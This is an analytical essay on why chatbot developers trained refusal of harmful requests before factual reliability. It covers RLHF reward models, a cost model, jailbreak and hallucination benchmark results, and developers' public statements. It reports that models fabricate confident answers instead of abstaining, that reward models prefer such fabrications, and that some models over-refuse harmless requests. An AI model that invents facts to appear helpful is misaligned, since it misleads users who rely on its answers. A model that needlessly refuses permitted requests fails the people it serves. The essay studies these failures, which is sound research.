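# Commercial and reputational incentives to train refusal ahead of factual reliability in chatbots

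## The explanation, its parts and its rivals

Companies that build AI chatbots, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, train their models to avoid both harmful outputs and false answers. Harmful outputs are offensive, dangerous or useful to a wrongdoer, such as a racist joke or instructions for a bomb. False answers get facts wrong, though they may be polite. According to a common explanation, the companies dealt with harmful outputs first for commercial reasons. Harmful outputs brought bad press and the risk of regulation, while companies saw invented facts as a limitation of the technology that better models would eventually remove.

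Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar come close to the commercial half of this explanation in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*. They write that releasing a product like ChatGPT to ordinary consumers would have been unthinkable until 2021, although GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, could already write homework essays. The main barrier was the models' tendency to repeat offensive stereotypes from their training data. Once OpenAI had trained most of that away, it had a product, and a multi-billion-dollar industry followed. Narayanan and colleagues call the older models "too unreliable" for consumers, but they are referring almost entirely to offensiveness rather than factual errors. Their essay gives a commercial reason to remove offensive text but no evidence that the same reason led anyone to put accuracy second.

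### Refusal, abstention, fabrication and RLHF

Refusal means that a model declines a request because fulfilling it would do harm or break the developer's policy, as when a user asks for help planning a bank robbery. Abstention means that a model declines because it lacks the information, as when a user asks for a stranger's birthday and the model answers "I don't know". If the model makes up a date instead, that is a fabrication, which developers usually call a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the lead author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

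Refusal and abstention can look the same to a user. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote matched questions to separate them. One template asks for somebody's phone number. The model should abstain if the person is fictional and refuse if the person is real and the number is private. They then compared the internal activity of six small open models on questions the models declined and near-identical questions they answered. The shifts in activity that accompanied refusing and abstaining had similar directions (a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most, where 1 would mean identical), though each also had a component of its own. The study used only questions on which all six models already behaved as intended, so the result applies to models that do abstain and doesn't explain why others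 guess.

Researchers use the terms "abstention" and "refusal" differently. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) counts declining for lack of knowledge and declining over potential harm as abstention, whereas *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) uses "refusal" only for models that decline on grounds of safety and ethics. An analysis of incentives should separate the two behaviours, because a company can have strong reasons to train one and weak reasons to train the other.

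A common tool for training either is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which moves a model towards the answers that human raters prefer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI did it for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the researchers tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt. From the rankings the researchers trained a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score, and finally they trained the first model to produce answers that score highly. For each pair of answers to a prompt x, the reward model learns by making this quantity small:

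−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Here r is the score, y_w the answer the rater preferred, y_l the other answer, and σ the logistic function, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability. An answer's accuracy affects the formula only through the rater's choice, so if a contractor cannot spot an invented date, the answer containing it can still be y_w.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, describes one dataset for harm and another that covered helpfulness and honesty together. For the combined dataset, crowdworkers asked the model for ordinary help and picked the more "helpful and honest" of two replies. For the harm dataset, they tried to provoke the model, for instance into helping with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply, so that training could steer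 the model away from such replies.

### The explanation in four claims

The common explanation runs together four claims, any of which can hold while the others fail:

- Refusal advanced faster than factual reliability, which is the extent to which a model's statements are true and its confidence matches its accuracy.
- Harmful outputs cost developers more than fabrications.
- Developers classed fabrication as a capability problem, for better models to solve.
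- Later court cases over fabricated legal citations raised the cost of fabrication.

The relative pace of progress on refusal and factual reliability is easy to mismeasure. A model that refuses everything never produces a harmful output and, as Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that always answers "I don't know" never errs. A fair comparison has to count both needless abstention and over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests, such as one asking how to kill a frozen computer program.

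In the second of these claims, "cost" means cost to the developer, which can be far smaller than the harm. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) assumes, but does not measure, that the public typically bears the harm from hazards such as disinformation, and that the organisations deploying the models may be held responsible only when the law finds them liable. This premise explains why a very common failure might have little effect on the company that built the model.

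Evidence of how developers classed fabrication would come from their documents and organisation. They may have classed it as a technical problem because it is one, rather than for commercial reasons. Bai and colleagues call honesty a crucial goal, but explain in the same footnote that they did not focus on it because they believed techniques other than pure human feedback might train it more efficiently.

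The claim about court cases depends on attribution, meaning whether the public, a court or a customer blames the developer or the user for a failure. The courts imposed sanctions (penalties such as fines, costs or the loss of a case) on lawyers and litigants. A lawyer who files a chatbot's text is a deployer, the company or professional that puts a model to use, while the developer is the company that built it. A sanction on the deployer affects the developer only if customers leave, bargain harder or sue.

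### Rival explanations

Refusal may have come first simply because it was easier to train and grade. A rater can recognise an insult on sight but has to look up a court case to find out that it was made up. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* describes a similar asymmetry in ChatGPT itself, where a developer can add restrictions to prevent racist remarks but nothing in the underlying word-by-word prediction checks whether a statement is true. If ease explains the order, refusal should have come first at every developer, including those with little reputation to lose. Factual reliability should also have improved whenever checking truth became easier, regardless of press coverage.

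Harm was not always easy to grade, though. Ouyang and colleagues first had contractors mark whether an output was "potentially harmful", but gave this up because it took too much speculation about how people would use the text. They switched to narrower questions, such as whether an answer contained violent or sexual content or denigrated a protected group. To assess truth, they similarly had contractors mark whether a model had made things up in tasks like summarising, where everything in the answer should come from the source text. Each problem, then, had a part that raters could settle with a yes or a no, and a part that was hard to judge.

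Another rival explanation emphasizes demand, since users and benchmarks reward answering. In an experiment with 599 people, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, found that participants were most satisfied with true answers, less satisfied with fabrications, and least satisfied when the system said it was unable to answer, even though they rated the fabrications as less accurate than the true answers. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked give no credit for "I don't know". Tim Sanders of the software marketplace G2 says in Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025), "Accuracy costs money. Being helpful drives adoption." Sanders is an outsider to the labs, so this is his opinion about their motives.

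If demand explains why refusal came before factual reliability, abstention should lag even at developers that know how to train it, and a change in what benchmarks score or customers pay for should shift their effort more than a scandal would. This rival explanation is also commercial, but it assumes that developers fear losing sales with a cautious model more than they fear headlines about false answers.

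Developers may also have put refusal first because they judged harmful outputs to be worse than factual errors. Bomb instructions can kill people, and a wrong birthday rarely does. If developers ranked problems by severity, they should have worked hard on dangerous questions that journalists never ask, worked less on swearing and crude jokes, and given early attention to fabrications that can injure somebody, such as a false drug dose. The common explanation predicts instead that effort follows publicity, so that an embarrassing but harmless remark gets a quick repair. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because grave harms also make headlines, so their predictions agree in most cases.

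### A simple cost model

A rough formula makes the commercial explanation more exact:

expected cost = number of failures × chance of public notice × chance that the developer gets the blame × cost per blamed case

The figures below are inventions, chosen only to show how the terms combine. They apply to one million answers.

| | Failures | Chance of notice | Chance of blame | Cost per blamed case | Expected cost |
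|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs | 10 | 0.01 | 1 | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Fabrications | 50,000 | 0.0001 | 0.05 | $10,000 | $2,500 |
| Fabrications, with more blame and a higher cost | 50,000 | 0.0001 | 0.5 | $100,000 | $250,000 |

On the starting figures, fabrications are 5,000 times as common as harmful outputs but cost the developer a fortieth as much in total. A company that looked only at this calculation would work on refusal first. The order reverses if the chance of blame and the cost per case both rise tenfold. Either increase alone would raise the cost of fabrications only to $25,000, which is not enough. Even if the developer were blamed for every fabrication the public noticed, the total at $10,000 a case would be only $50,000. Publicity alone could reverse the order only if the public noticed more than forty times as many fabrications as before.

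The blame term matters for deterrence in general. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue that a chance of escaping liability weakens deterrence, and that courts should make up for it by raising damages through punitive awards. If a developer had a one-in-twenty chance of being blamed, the penalty in each blamed case would have to be twenty times the harm for the expected penalty to equal the harm.

Some of the invented values are open to dispute. A blame term of 1 for harmful outputs is somewhat high, since a developer can fairly disclaim some responsibility when a user has deliberately tricked a chatbot into producing offensive text, as Narayanan and colleagues observe. Halving the term still leaves $50,000, twenty times the starting figure for fabrications. The cost of a fabrication also depends on who receives it, and for some customers it was below zero. Shane Orlick, president of Jasper AI,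 which supplies language models to marketing firms, told Fortune (2023) that his customers found hallucinations "an added bonus" because they were a source of ideas.

Failures can affect a developer even when it isn't blamed for them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to its model to several competing firms. In the main version, the firms bear all the costs of accidents, and the provider faces no liability or direct reputational damage. The provider still has a reason to invest in safety, because firms will pay more for a safer model. But it may invest too little, because its fees capture only part of the investment's value to everyone else. A blame term near zero would therefore weaken a developer's incentive to prevent failures but not eliminate it.

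Tsoy writes a firm's cost per unit of output as a + b/n^β, where n is the effective number of safety-training examples, b is the size of the penalty that training can reduce, and β is how easily the model learns. Tsoy does not compare refusal with factual reliability, but the formula helps distinguish two explanations. The commercial explanation is that b was larger for harmful outputs than for fabrications. The other is that β was larger for refusal, meaning that refusal was easier to train. Either difference could leave a company with a chatbot that refuses well but is factually unreliable.

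This calculation leaves out the revenue a developer loses when the model declines to answer. Abstention affects far more ordinary questions than refusal does. On the starting figures, avoiding all ten harmful outputs saves $100,000. If the model has to refuse 1,000 requests to catch those ten, 990 of its refusals are over-refusals, but refusal still pays as long as each refusal costs less than $100 in lost business. Avoiding the fabrications by abstaining saves $2,500 over at least 50,000 questions, so abstention pays only if each "I don't know" costs less than five cents. With more blame and the higher cost per case, that limit rises to $5.

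Replacing a fabrication with a correct answer doesn't lose a developer the revenue that abstention does. A developer concerned about sales therefore has reason to prefer better models to more abstention, and could classify fabrication as a capability problem without considering the risk of scandal.

### Evidence about motive

Motive is harder to establish than cost. Social scientists who study single cases use process tracing, which grades evidence by how much it can prove. According to the website BetterEvaluation, a hoop test sets a condition that an explanation must meet to stay viable, while a straw-in-the-wind test gives weak support without ruling anything in or out. Whether refusal improved faster than factual reliability is a hoop test for the incentive explanation. If it did not, there is nothing to explain, but a pass would not favor this explanation over its rivals, because they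 also predict faster progress on refusal.

Developers' published statements, including system cards (the reports on tests, risks and safeguards that they publish with a model), contain only the reasons a company was willing to print, and an awkward admission deserves more weight than a flattering one. A quick fix after a public failure suggests that the company reacts to bad press, though it may also have cared about the harm. Training experiments can show whether refusal or factual reliability was harder to achieve, but not which one managers wanted. Court records and regulators' orders show who paid, and evidence from users, business customers and insurers shows what the market rewarded, though developers may have misjudged both.

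*Teaching Process Tracing* (2011) distinguishes hypotheses that exclude each other from coincident ones, which contribute independently to the same outcome. Confirming one coincident hypothesis does not test the other. Most rivals to the commercial explanation are coincident, since refusal may have been both easier to train and better for business. The most informative cases are those where the explanations predict different responses, such as a fabrication for which the public blamed the developer. If incentives were the main reason, the company should have put as much effort into fixing the problem as it did into fixing harmful outputs, whereas if training difficulty was the main reason, the embarrassment should have changed little.

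## Measured progress on refusal and on factual accuracy

One way to compare progress on two different kinds of failure is to take the share of an old model's failures that its successor removed:

share removed = (old failure rate − new failure rate) / old failure rate

If a model gave forbidden help on 10% of test requests and its successor did so on 2%, the failure rate fell by 80%. The same calculation works for false answers. By this measure, refusal improved more than factual accuracy when GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5 in 2023. It did not improve more in the generation before, and from 2025 on, which of the two improved more depends on the test and the model.

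### InstructGPT and GPT-4

When OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in 2022, truthfulness improved more than toxicity fell. Ouyang and colleagues found that on summarising and similar tasks, InstructGPT made something up 21% of the time, about half as often as GPT-3 (41%). It also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often on TruthfulQA, a set of questions with tempting false answers. On RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of text openings for a model to continue, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt told both to be respectful. It did not improve significantly on two tests of bias.

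These tests measure whether a model continues a passage politely, not whether it refuses to continue. But according to Narayanan and colleagues, offensive text was the failure that kept earlier models off the consumer market. OpenAI's gain on it was only half its gain on fabrication.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) claims that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. On RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-4 produced toxic continuations 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. On factual accuracy, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on nine internal tests that OpenAI had designed to trick models. Factual errors on these tests probably fell by less than 82%. A 19-point gain would be that large a reduction only if GPT-3.5 had answered about 23% of the questions wrong, and it probably missed more because the questions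 were so adversarial.

Outside researchers tested the same two models and got very different results depending on what they counted.

| Measure | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses to disallowed requests (OpenAI) | not stated | not stated | 82% |
| Toxic continuations (OpenAI) | 6.48% | 0.73% | 89% |
| Invented references presented as real (*ChatGPT as Research Scientist*) | 36.0% | 5.4% | 85% |
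| All invented references (*ChatGPT as Research Scientist*) | 39.1% | 23.1% | 41% |
| Outputs with factual errors (*An Evaluation on Large Language Model Outputs*) | 34.7% | 34.7% | 0% |

The two rows on references come from *ChatGPT as Research Scientist* (2024), which tested the models as research librarians. GPT-4 still invented many references, but it said they were fictional 84% of the time, compared with 12% for GPT-3.5. Only references presented as real count as fabrications, so the relevant figure is 85%, and on this task GPT-4 improved as much on fabrication as on refusal. However, *An Evaluation on Large Language Model Outputs* (2023) counted factual errors of any kind in the models' text and found no improvement.

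GPT-4's training also had mixed effects on its factual reliability. OpenAI found that the model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA before RLHF, and much better afterwards. But before RLHF the model was well calibrated, meaning that when it put 70% on an answer, it was right about 70% of the time. The later training made its calibration considerably worse.

### Why the two sets of scores share no scale

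Developers usually build a refusal test from requests they already know to be bad and train against requests of the same kind, so scores climb towards 100% and stop being informative. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company's recent models were close to perfect on its standard set of disallowed requests. OpenAI announced that it would stop publishing that set and use a harder one, with long conversations modelled on real traffic. It built the harder set around cases that its existing models still got wrong.

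Researchers try to make factual tests hard from the start. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. They used an automated system to write 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, and tried the questions on models from many developers to make sure they were difficult. For one question, the model must give the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place. An answer of 24.8 is right, 25 is partly right, 28.0 is wrong, and "I'm not certain" counts as an abstention. The model has no search tool and is told to answer only if it is confident.

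After models began to do well on the benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, dropped the easy questions. Most models' scores fell as a result, though the models had not changed.

Scores depend on how hard the designers made each test, so a refusal score of 99% and a factual score of 55% can't show that refusal is nearly solved and factual accuracy half solved. When OpenAI rebuilt its refusal test from difficult cases, its models no longer scored close to perfect on refusal either.

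Refusal and accuracy scores also treat caution differently. OpenAI's usual refusal metric is the share of responses that are "not unsafe", so even a needless refusal counts as a pass. Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly, so abstaining counts as a failure. The equivalent of "not unsafe" for factual questions would be the share of responses that are "not wrong", which would count "I don't know" as a pass. Calculating it requires a test that counts right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.

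SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience use the term "hallucination rate" for different fractions. For SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reports wrong answers as a share of all questions. For AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues report wrong answers as a share of the questions the model did not get right, which measures how often it guesses when it doesn't know. GPT-5's reasoning version, which works through a problem before replying, answered 55% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 40% wrongly, and abstained on the other 5%. Its hallucination rate is 40% by OpenAI's definition and about 89% by AA-Omniscience's (40 out of 45).

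### GPT-5 and the models it replaced

GPT-5 came in a reasoning version, which replaced o3, and a fast version, which replaced GPT-4o. OpenAI ran the same refusal and factual tests on both pairs, so these pairs allow a closer comparison than most.

The refusal figures come from a jailbreak test, in which OpenAI took requests the model should refuse and added known tricks for getting around refusals. Another AI model then graded whether the output broke OpenAI's policy. The SimpleQA figures are for models without web access. To test factual accuracy in everyday use, OpenAI took prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations, let the models browse the web, and had a grading model with web access look for factual errors. Human checkers agreed with that grader 75% of the time on whether a claim was true.

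| Failure | o3 to GPT-5 (reasoning) | Share removed | GPT-4o to GPT-5 (fast) | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak, non-violent crime | 1.5% to 0.5% | 67% | 6.3% to 6.6% | −5% |
| Jailbreak, violence | 0.8% to 0.1% | 88% | 4.5% to 5.2% | −16% |
| Jailbreak, abuse, disinformation and hate | 0.5% to 0.1% | 80% | 1.9% to 2.2% | −16% |
| Jailbreak, sexual content | 0.9% to 0.5% | 44% | 3.9% to 3.3% | 15% |
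| SimpleQA, wrong answers | 46% to 40% | 13% | 52% to 47% | 10% |
| Everyday prompts, claims with an error | not stated | 65% | not stated | 26% |
| Everyday prompts, responses with a major error | not stated | 78% | not stated | 44% |

For the reasoning model, whether refusal or factual accuracy improved faster depends on the factual test used. Failures fell by 68% across the four jailbreak rows combined and by 13% on SimpleQA, so on that comparison refusal improved about five times as fast. Measured by major errors in everyday prompts, factual accuracy improved slightly faster than refusal. The fast model's results contradict the common explanation on every factual test, since its factual errors fell while its jailbreak failures stayed about the same. On OpenAI's harder refusal set, the fast model was significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content,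 but significantly better on requests for help with crime.

The comparison also depends on whether progress is measured in relative or absolute terms. Going from 0.8% to 0.1% removes 88% of the failures, while the fall on SimpleQA from 46% to 40% removes 13%. But the first changes the outcome of only seven requests in a thousand, and the second changes the outcome of sixty questions in a thousand. OpenAI describes the reasoning model's jailbreak results as generally "on par" with o3, which is fair when both models pass about 99% of the time.

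It is also hard to say how much of the factual gain came from knowing more and how much from browsing better. OpenAI reports that the reasoning model made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3 on long, open-ended answers, with browsing on or off. Better browsing therefore can't explain the whole gain, but scores on SimpleQA, which tests recall of obscure facts, hardly changed.

### Refusal in 2026

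OpenAI's scores on the harder refusal set have mostly stayed about the same. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship in July 2026. Between those two models, the failure rate fell from 8.4% to 2.7% on sexual content involving minors and from 7.4% to 5.5% on self-harm, but rose from 4.5% to 6.6% on violent crime and from 20% to 29.2% on gore. OpenAI says the new models perform much like earlier ones, except on gore. These rates apply to conversations that OpenAI selected because they were difficult, and they leave out the filters that run alongside the model in the product.

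Some of the change in scores comes from the grading. When OpenAI first published results for GPT-5.5, the model scored 0.868 on hate, well below its predecessor's 0.943. OpenAI investigated and found that the failures came from requests to translate text containing disallowed content, which its policy permits. In the GPT-5.6 card, where OpenAI merged the hate and harassment tests, GPT-5.5 scores a perfect 1.000. The large improvement between the two cards does not necessarily mean that the model changed.

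OpenAI also estimated how often GPT-5.6 Sol breaks policy in ordinary use. It took past ChatGPT conversations, had the model write a new final reply to each, and labelled the results automatically. It expected about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies to break the harassment policy. The rate of disallowed sexual content was 0.07% of replies, up from 0.05% with GPT-5.5, but the two models were about equal overall.

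By contrast, about 5.8% of replies from GPT-5.2's reasoning version contained a major factual error, according to Aigazine, a trade site summarising OpenAI's system card for that model. The figure was 7.3% for GPT-5 and 8.8% for GPT-5.1, so progress on accuracy was uneven too. By these figures, major factual errors were roughly 80 times as common as disallowed sexual content. The comparison is loose because the models and graders differ. More importantly, most users never ask for anything forbidden, while nearly every reply contains facts that could be wrong, so a model could be equally bad at both and still produce far more factual errors.

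The same figures allow a rough check of the cost model above, which used invented rates of 50,000 fabrications and 10 harmful outputs per million answers. The fabrication rate is close to the reported rate of major errors, although not every major error is a fabrication. The harmful output rate is too low by a factor of at least 70, unless it covers only outputs serious enough to interest a journalist.

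Refusal seems to have improved again in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did as well as GPT-5.6 Sol or better across the safety evaluations, except for a small, statistically insignificant decline on hateful images. The card also reports that Astra refused fewer harmless requests, so over-refusal apparently doesn't explain the gain.

Part of Astra's lead on known jailbreaks comes from the test's design, though. OpenAI had attacker models write prompts that would defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to score badly. The factual test in the same card has a similar bias. OpenAI took conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an older model, and found that Astra made "substantially fewer" errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. Any new model would have some advantage on questions chosen because its predecessors failed them. Astra also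 improved against a different set of jailbreak attackers that OpenAI had kept out of its training, which is better evidence of a real gain.

### Factual accuracy in 2026

AA-Omniscience covers several developers and penalises wrong answers. Its main score is

100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

so a model that abstains on everything gets zero. In November 2025 that would have placed it fourth out of 36, as only three models scored above zero. Jackson and colleagues also found that a model's general ability did not reliably predict its score. Llama 3.1 405B, an older open model, did better than several newer and more capable ones, which is awkward for the view that better models will fix the problem by themselves.

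The number of wrong answers can be calculated from the published accuracy and either the net score or the hallucination rate. The figures below for 2026 models are based on successive editions of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, including those published after the releases of GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. All figures are approximate, and rows may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

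| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Wrong, as a share of answers not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Original questions* | | | | |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (Anthropic) | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 55% | 22% | 23% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
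| *Version 1.1, October 2026* | | | | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

Later models from OpenAI and Anthropic gave many more right answers but were no better at abstaining. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, right answers rose by 18 points and wrong answers fell by a quarter. From Claude 4.1 Opus to Claude Fable 5.1, right answers rose by 31 points and wrong answers fell by 23%. When Claude 4.1 Opus didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about half the time, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 did so nearly three quarters of the time. The questions Claude Fable 5.1 still gets wrong are presumably harder, which may also make it more difficult to recognize when to abstain. One would expect this pattern if common scoring methods reward guessing, as Kalai and colleagues argue.

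Google's models changed in a different way. At the benchmark's launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro's hallucination rate was more than three times the 28% of Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. In October 2026, it put Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Gemini 4 Argon at 4%. Within about a year, Google's models had gone from nearly always guessing to usually abstaining when they lacked the correct answer. Gemini 4 Carbon still got more than half the questions right, and it has the highest net score on the benchmark, 54, although Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly.

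MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, on an earlier edition of the leaderboard, but it is a very small model and must have abstained on almost everything it couldn't answer. Gemini 4 Carbon's result is more impressive because of the correct answers that came with it.

OpenAI has also reported factual gains in its everyday models. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, the company says GPT-5.5 Instant, which became ChatGPT's default model, made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance. On conversations where users had flagged an error, it made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims. These are OpenAI's internal results, but they again show how much the measured gain depends on the choice of prompts, even for the same two models.

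### How uneven the progress was

Refusal advanced faster than factual accuracy in 2023. GPT-4 had 82% to 89% fewer failures than GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's two measures of harmful output, while independent tests of factual accuracy ranged from no improvement to an 85% reduction in errors. Refusal's lead was very small when compared with progress on invented references, but very large when compared with progress on factual errors in general.

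That lead doesn't extend across the whole period. In 2022, fabrication fell about twice as much as toxicity. In 2025, GPT-5's reasoning model improved on both refusal and factual accuracy, while its fast model improved only on factual accuracy. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI's refusal scores were roughly flat on hard cases, while factual accuracy was still rising at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google cut wrong answers sharply. Abstention lagged the longest, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models still rarely abstained on AA-Omniscience in 2026.

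So the common explanation passes its hoop test for 2023, but more narrowly than its supporters might expect. The refusal figures all come from OpenAI's tests of its own models, which makes this result less reliable. Other developers may have followed a different course.

The figures also do not measure how much effort developers made, because progress depends partly on how difficult each problem is. OpenAI says reducing factual errors was one of its focuses in training GPT-5, yet wrong answers on SimpleQA fell by only 13%. For GPT-5.6, it used over 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search for universal jailbreaks, and the model's scores on ordinary refusal tests barely moved. Developers' documents do not make their priorities much clearer. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed the documents of five organisations and found that all five named truthfulness as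 a core aim alongside helpfulness and harmlessness, but rarely specified which should take priority when these aims conflict.

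## What developers wrote and said about the two problems

In 2022 Anthropic and OpenAI gave mainly technical reasons for false answers. Google's executives described a reputational risk, telling employees that users could lose trust in the company if its chatbot made things up. That contradicts the common explanation's premise that reputational risk came from harmful outputs and hardly at all from invented facts.

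A reason is technical if it concerns what training can achieve, commercial if it concerns sales or market position, reputational if it concerns trust in the company, and moral if it concerns harm to other people. The categories overlap because a company that loses its users' trust usually loses revenue too.

### Anthropic's papers of 2022

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, whose paper came out in April 2022, covered honesty in their helpfulness data and told their crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful". But they did not expect the workers to do much fact-checking. The workers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work, which Bai and colleagues say are probably one of the simplest lies to debunk.

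Anthropic collected more data on helpfulness than on harm. Its first batch had 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harm, and later batches added 74,000 for helpfulness and only 2,000 for harm. But the extra helpfulness data would have done little to improve honesty where the workers couldn't tell which reply was false.

Anthropic found that its preference model, the company's term for the reward model that scores answers, could favour a polished but misleading reply over one that admitted ignorance. On a test of paired replies, the model picked the better reply 86% of the time, but it was confidently wrong on three pairs, all of this kind. In the worst case, a question about how US presidential elections work, it strongly favoured a reply saying that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs 250 votes. The real figures are 538 and 270. The other reply apologised for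 not knowing and suggested a Google search.

Bai and colleagues point out that Anthropic's researchers wrote this reply by hand, so it was unlike the machine-written text the preference model had learned from. Even so, seven months before ChatGPT's launch, Anthropic had publicly admitted that its training signal could favour making up an answer over declining to answer.

Anthropic gave a technical reason for not concentrating on honesty. Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to have the greatest advantage where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to turn into rules. Intuitions about offensiveness fit that description. They wrote that many sources of truth do not depend on human judgment, so they hoped other methods would help with honesty. They thought their training would combine well with WebGPT and GopherCite, two systems that searched for evidence to support their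 answers.

This reason is sensible, but it only explains why a team already committed to human feedback would start with harm. A company that cared most about honesty could have started with a method suited to it. Bai and colleagues also made one partly commercial remark, that models trained this way would probably be "more user-friendly and deployable" than raw ones. They meant training for both helpfulness and harmlessness, so the remark gives no reason to put either ahead of accuracy.

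By December 2022 Anthropic had a technique that relied much less on human feedback. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how a model judged replies against written principles. Anthropic applied the technique to harm first, using it to make a purely helpful assistant harmless as well. One could take this as a sign of the company's priorities, but there is also a technical explanation. A model can often recognise a threat or a slur from the text alone, but it can't catch a false birthday if it doesn't know the real one.

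### OpenAI and the launch of ChatGPT

In its earlier work on InstructGPT, OpenAI told contractors labelling training data to treat helpfulness as the most important criterion, ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, according to Chalkidis, who quotes the InstructGPT paper at length. The contractors put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. Bai and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT had no harmlessness training, which may explain why its truthfulness improved more than its toxicity did. However, OpenAI was already paying special attention to harm when it hired the contractors, choosing people who were good at detecting sensitive content.

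In its post of November 30, 2022 introducing ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) listed five limitations. It began with "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" and gave three reasons why these were hard to fix:

- There was no source of truth during reinforcement learning, only people's rankings.
- Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly.
- Demonstrations misled the model, because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows and the human trainer can only write what the trainer knows.

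Demonstrations can teach the wrong lesson when the trainer and the model know different things. Suppose a trainer knows the population of a small town and writes it as the example answer. A model that never learned that number is taught to produce one anyway. If the trainer doesn't know the population and writes "I don't know", a model that does know it learns to withhold it.

All three reasons are technical, and training experiments can test them. But they don't quite match the common explanation that developers expected fabrication to disappear as models improved. OpenAI described faults in the training method, and a larger model trained the same way would still have them. OpenAI did promise regular updates, but it promised them for every limitation on the list, including the model's failures to refuse.

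OpenAI also presented refusal as unsolved, writing that ChatGPT would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions or exhibit biased behavior" despite efforts to make it refuse. It credited RLHF with substantially reducing both harmful and untruthful outputs. It also advertised the new model with a factual question about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the US in 2015. InstructGPT replied that Columbus had been very excited to be there, whereas ChatGPT pointed out that he died in 1506.

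The two problems differed most clearly in the protection OpenAI added around the model. For harmful content, it had the Moderation API, a separate filter that could warn about or block some kinds of unsafe text. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that OpenAI also used its own staff and outside workers to monitor content. OpenAI's post described no similar check for false answers. The company invited users to report any problem but said it was particularly interested in harmful outputs that could occur in ordinary use.

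OpenAI also tolerated needless caution more readily in moderation than in answers to factual questions. It released its moderation filter even though it expected the filter to block some harmless text "for now". But it cited the same kind of error, declining a question the model could have answered, as a reason why factual mistakes were hard to fix. This technical reason is also a commercial one, because a product that often says "I don't know" is less useful. It supports the rival explanation based on demand more than the one based on bad press.

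Journalists noticed ChatGPT's false answers at once. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is OpenAI’s latest fix for GPT-3* (2022), published on launch day, said in its headline that the model "still spews nonsense". Within two weeks, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted that it was "a mistake to be relying on it for anything important right now" and that OpenAI had a lot of work to do on "robustness and truthfulness". According to VentureBeat, he ended the thread by recommending ChatGPT for "fun creative inspiration" and advising against using it for factual queries.

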